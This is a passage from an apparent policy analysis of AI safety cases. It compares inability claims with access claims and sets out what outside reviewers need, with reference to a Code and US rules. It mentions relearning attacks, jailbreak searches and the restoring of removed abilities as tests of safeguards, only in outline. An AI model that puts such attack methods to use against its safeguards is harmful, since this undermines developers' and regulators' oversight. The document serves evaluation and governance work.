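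Feakins and colleagues respond to two other critics who doubt that safety cases help at all. Greenblatt argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues object that a developer needs only one compelling safety case and can then stop testing. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence throughout development, and that safety engineers keep reassessing a system until it goes out of service. They agree that a badly made safety case can become "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision without scrutiny.

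This answers Bowen and colleagues well but Greenblatt only partly. A company that writes the safety case for its own product has an incentive to look for favourable evidence, and that incentive remains even if the company keeps looking for years. Independent reviewers can help if they have enough access to find unfavourable evidence, so the Code's rules on outside evaluators matter more than the format of the document.

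The complaint about concentrating on deployment also fits some arguments better than others. It fits an argument that depends on one round of capability tests before launch, but it fits Clymer and colleagues' template for access claims less well. In that template, the red team keeps working and the developer keeps estimating risk after launch, although the template includes little about how the developer should train the model.

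### What reviewers need to check each claim

The table compares what a reviewer needs for each claim and how far the reviewer can get.

| Need | Inability claim | Access claim |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Weights or fine-tuning access, a version that does not refuse, and, for removal, training records and ideally a control model | The system as customers use it, details of the safeguards, and the developer's monitoring results |
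| Repeating the test | Anyone with the hardware can do it on published weights, but a hosted model requires the developer's help | Possible only while the same safeguards are running, and usually with the developer's permission |
| Known effort | Computing, training data and time spent on prompts and tools | Testers' hours, skill, tools and number of attempts |
| How long the result stays valid | Until someone finds a better way to draw out or restore the ability | Until someone finds a new attack or the developer changes the safeguards |
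| Remedy if the claim fails | Add safeguards to a hosted model or withdraw it; published copies remain | Patch the safeguard, ban the user or suspend the model |

The Code meets many of these needs. It says evaluation teams, including outside ones, should get access to the model's internal activity where appropriate, a version with the fewest safeguards, and relevant information about the training data. They should also have enough time, which the Code suggests is at least 20 business days for most evaluations. That is long enough to run a relearning attack or have experts search for a jailbreak, but much too short for a laboratory trial with novices. The Code does not require developers to train a control model, which a reviewer would need to interpret a relearning attack properly.

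The main advantage of an inability claim about published weights is that others can repeat the tests. A sceptic can also change the training data and try a stronger attack without asking permission.

The rules suggest that officials find an inability claim easiest to accept when a model is clearly too weak to be dangerous. For such a model, the Code lets a developer proceed without the safeguards of a higher tier, and the American draft lets the developer start with inexpensive tests. The requirements for knowledge removal are stricter. Both documents treat filtering as a safeguard, and the developer has to show that it withstands attack.

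Officials have been willing to accept access claims for capable models despite the long record of jailbreaks, but they want continuing evidence. The Code calls for regular updates, AISI recommends regular reassessment, and the US government let Fable 5 return on conditions that Anthropic must keep meeting. This is probably partly because a regulator can act when a hosted model's safeguards fail. With published weights, the regulator's main decision comes before release, when it knows least about what attackers will be able to do.
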